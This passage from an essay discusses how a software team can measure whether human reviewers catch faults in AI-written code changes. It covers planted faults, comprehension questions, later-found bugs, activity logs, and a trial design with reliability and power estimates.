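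A software team would collect results much more slowly than an airport. A reviewer who reads for one hour a day gets through about 345 changes of 200 lines in a year. At the airport's rate, 10 of these would contain a seeded fault. Ten reviewers would see 100 such changes between them, and reading those 100 would take about 67 hours in total. If they caught 60 of the faults, the team's true catch rate for such faults would probably be between 50% and 70%.

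Ten results per person are far too few for judging individuals. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners found fewer than 90% of them. A standard formula predicts the reliability *r*ₖ of a test that is *k* times as long as one with reliability *r*:

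*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With a tenth as many projections, reliability would fall to 0.19, so chance would account for about four-fifths of the differences between scores. Code reviewers may differ from one another more than screeners do, but a company that ranked them on ten faults a year would mostly be rewarding luck. It would also be shifting blame onto reviewers, as Elish and Green describe. A low team score is more useful as a reason to change the workload or the records.

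Unrealistic faults can spoil the measurement. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projections, and the screeners found visual flaws or implausible scenes in 34% of them. In interviews, screeners described guns lying on top of small purses, where anyone would notice them. People may then learn to look for signs of a projection instead of signs of a bomb. Bugs that an AI model plants in code could also show signs of being planted.

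Real faults from the past are a better source. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) built 1,800 review tasks by tracing bugs that people had confirmed back to the pull requests that introduced them. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging, but only 64.2% of those they had found afterwards. So a test made only of faults that reviewers caught before merging would probably be too easy.

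Faults like the one in the retry change need more preparation, because the description, log and tests all have to fit the same wrong belief. A team could give an agent an outdated copy of the bank's guide and let it write the whole change. For documents, the fault could be a changed refund deadline. Kates, Perche and colleagues (*Don't blink*, 2021) tested doctors by hiding either a misplaced exam finding or a quote from the television series *Doctor Who* in written radiology reports. An absurd sentence tests whether people read the text at all, while a plausible one also tests their judgement.

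The seeded fault must never reach customers. The safest method is probably to put it in a copy of a real change that is waiting for review, and have the software refuse to merge that copy even if someone approves it. Tests should run the copy away from live services, and other agents should have no access to it, since they might reuse the code. Once the reviewer has decided, the software can reveal the fault and show the original change. The reviewer will already have read most of the code, so less effort is wasted. They still need to check the original properly, because people may assume it is safe once they have found the planted fault. Buser and colleagues describe the same risk in baggage screening.

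Planting faults also means deceiving colleagues. Reviewers should know that they are being tested, as the airport's screeners did, but not which changes contain a planted fault. The person who set the agent's task should be told about the fault in advance, or they may be blamed for something they didn't cause. If a reviewer raises the right concern, the software should reveal the test immediately, so that they don't spend an afternoon asking the bank about it. Some people will still resent the tests, but the added faults may make reviewers less likely to miss real ones, since people tend to overlook targets they rarely see.

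### Asking what the change does

A check that takes less work is to ask reviewers a short question about some of the changes they approve. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) proposes this for tests of how well people work with AI. After handing in their work, candidates lose access to the AI and answer questions about what the work says or does. An answer counts as right if it describes the work correctly, even when the work is wrong. The paper cites research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code had passed every test.

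For the retry change, the question might be "If the bank takes the money but its reply gets lost, what does the function do next?" The function sends the request again, and a reviewer who works this out may notice the danger of a double charge. Asking before the reviewer decides could therefore improve the review, but the answer would no longer show what the reviewer had understood unaided. To measure that, the company should ask after the approval and let the reviewer withdraw the approval.

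People may also answer correctly without having understood the code, by guessing, copying the description or asking an AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends trying out such shortcuts before using a question. If the best shortcut succeeds with probability *c*, a test of middling difficulty needs this many times more questions for the same precision:

(1 + *c*) / (1 − *c*)

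A yes-or-no question, which people can guess correctly half the time, needs three times as many repetitions as one that nobody can guess. Even good questions measure whether reviewers understand a change, not whether they would catch an error in it. A reviewer could correctly explain all five payment attempts without considering how the bank treats them.

### Counting faults found later

Faults found after acceptance are at least real. When somebody fixes a bug, the team can trace the faulty lines to the change that introduced them and look up what its reviewer saw. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used this approach to compare agents' changes with people's, finding the fixes by keyword. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) also looked at how much accepted code people later rewrote or undid. Rewrites and reversals are less specific signs of faults, because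 people also rewrite sound code when plans change.

This evidence arrives slowly and is never complete. Suppose ten reviewers handle 3,450 changes a year, of which 1% are faulty. Attentive reviewers would approve about 14 faulty changes and inattentive ones about 29. If half of those surface within a year, the team would have to wait that long to learn whether the count was 7 or 15. A low count might also mean that agents made fewer mistakes, or that customers didn't report them.

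The count can still set an upper limit on the share of faults that reviewers catch. If they caught 20 real faults and another 10 surfaced later, they caught at most two-thirds, because more may remain undiscovered. The team can also look for patterns in the faults that reviewers missed. If several of the 10 involved assumptions about outside services, the team has a reason to change the record and can create better seeded faults based on those misses.

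### Time, clicks and comments

Review tools can easily log how long a page stayed open, which links a reviewer clicked and how many comments they wrote. These numbers measure activity, but people can look at something without noticing it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths, and one set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth. Twenty didn't report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

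Reading time is somewhat informative. Khojah and colleagues cite research in which people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs. But a review tool usually records how long the whole page was open, which includes time the reviewer spent on other files or away from the screen. An approval after 40 minutes is therefore only weak evidence that somebody understood the change, though approving 200 lines after 20 seconds is good evidence that nobody read them.

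Clicks and comments are also easy to produce without much thought. Zhong and colleagues found that people had 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code, but the extra rounds could reflect closer checking or more confusion. If managers set targets for any of these numbers, reviewers can meet them by leaving pages open and writing more comments.

### A trial of two record formats

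A company can test whether a new record helps by comparing it with the old one in an experiment. To test the five-line evidence summary, for example, the payment company could compare the agent's usual description with the same description plus the summary. The main outcome would be the share of faulty changes that reviewers approve. Researchers have planned similar experiments, but this one would use the company's own code and reviewers.

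The trial should also include correct changes, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models that checked restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same, and only the assistant's account of its own checking varied. The models caught nearly every error whichever account they saw, so counting only missed errors would have overlooked the main effect. As the account became more detailed, one model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, though the two most advanced models barely changed. People may react differently, and these errors were easy to spot because the evidence against them was always shown.

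The company could run its trial like this:

1. Choose 16 changes of about 50 lines, and prepare a sound and a faulty version of each.
2. Have someone who doesn't know where the faults are write the engineer's part of each summary, using the normal procedure. Otherwise the summaries will point to the faults more accurately than they would in daily work.
3. Show each reviewer every change once, in one version and one format. Each person reviews four faulty and four sound changes in each format.
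4. Rotate the order of the changes and the formats between reviewers. Keep the order of files within a change the same, because *First Come First Served* found that a defect's position can affect whether people find it.
5. Record the decision, the reason for it, the time taken and the reviewer's confidence. Count a fault as caught only if the reviewer identifies it, since they might reject the change for something unrelated.

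At 300 lines an hour, each person would need two 80-minute sessions. With 44 reviewers, the trial would take about 117 hours in total and produce 176 reviews of faulty changes in each format. It would then have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop in faulty approvals from 50% to 35%. This estimate assumes the reviews are independent, but each person does several, so the analysis has to allow for differences between reviewers and between changes. A team of ten would produce only 40 such reviews per format, enough to detect a drop from 50% to about 20%. Smaller companies would have to pool their data or accept a less precise estimate.

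The same drop in faulty approvals could have two different causes:

| Possible result | Faulty changes approved | Sound changes rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 50% | 10% | 1.3 |
| With summary, if reviewers judge better | 35% | 10% | 1.7 |
| With summary, if reviewers only become more suspicious | 35% | 20% | 1.2 |

In the last case, at a fault rate of 1%, reviewers with the summary would stop 1.5 more faulty changes in every 1,000 and reject 99 more sound ones. That might be worthwhile for payment code but not for a settings page. The company should decide before the trial how many extra rejections it would accept, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a limit that suits the result.

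Half of the changes in this trial are faulty, so reviewers will probably catch a larger share of the faults than they do at work, where faults are rare. This should distort the comparison between formats less than it distorts the catch rates. If the summary does better, the company can introduce it for a random selection of changes and use seeded faults to test whether it still helps after several months, when reviewers have seen hundreds of summaries, most of them for harmless changes.
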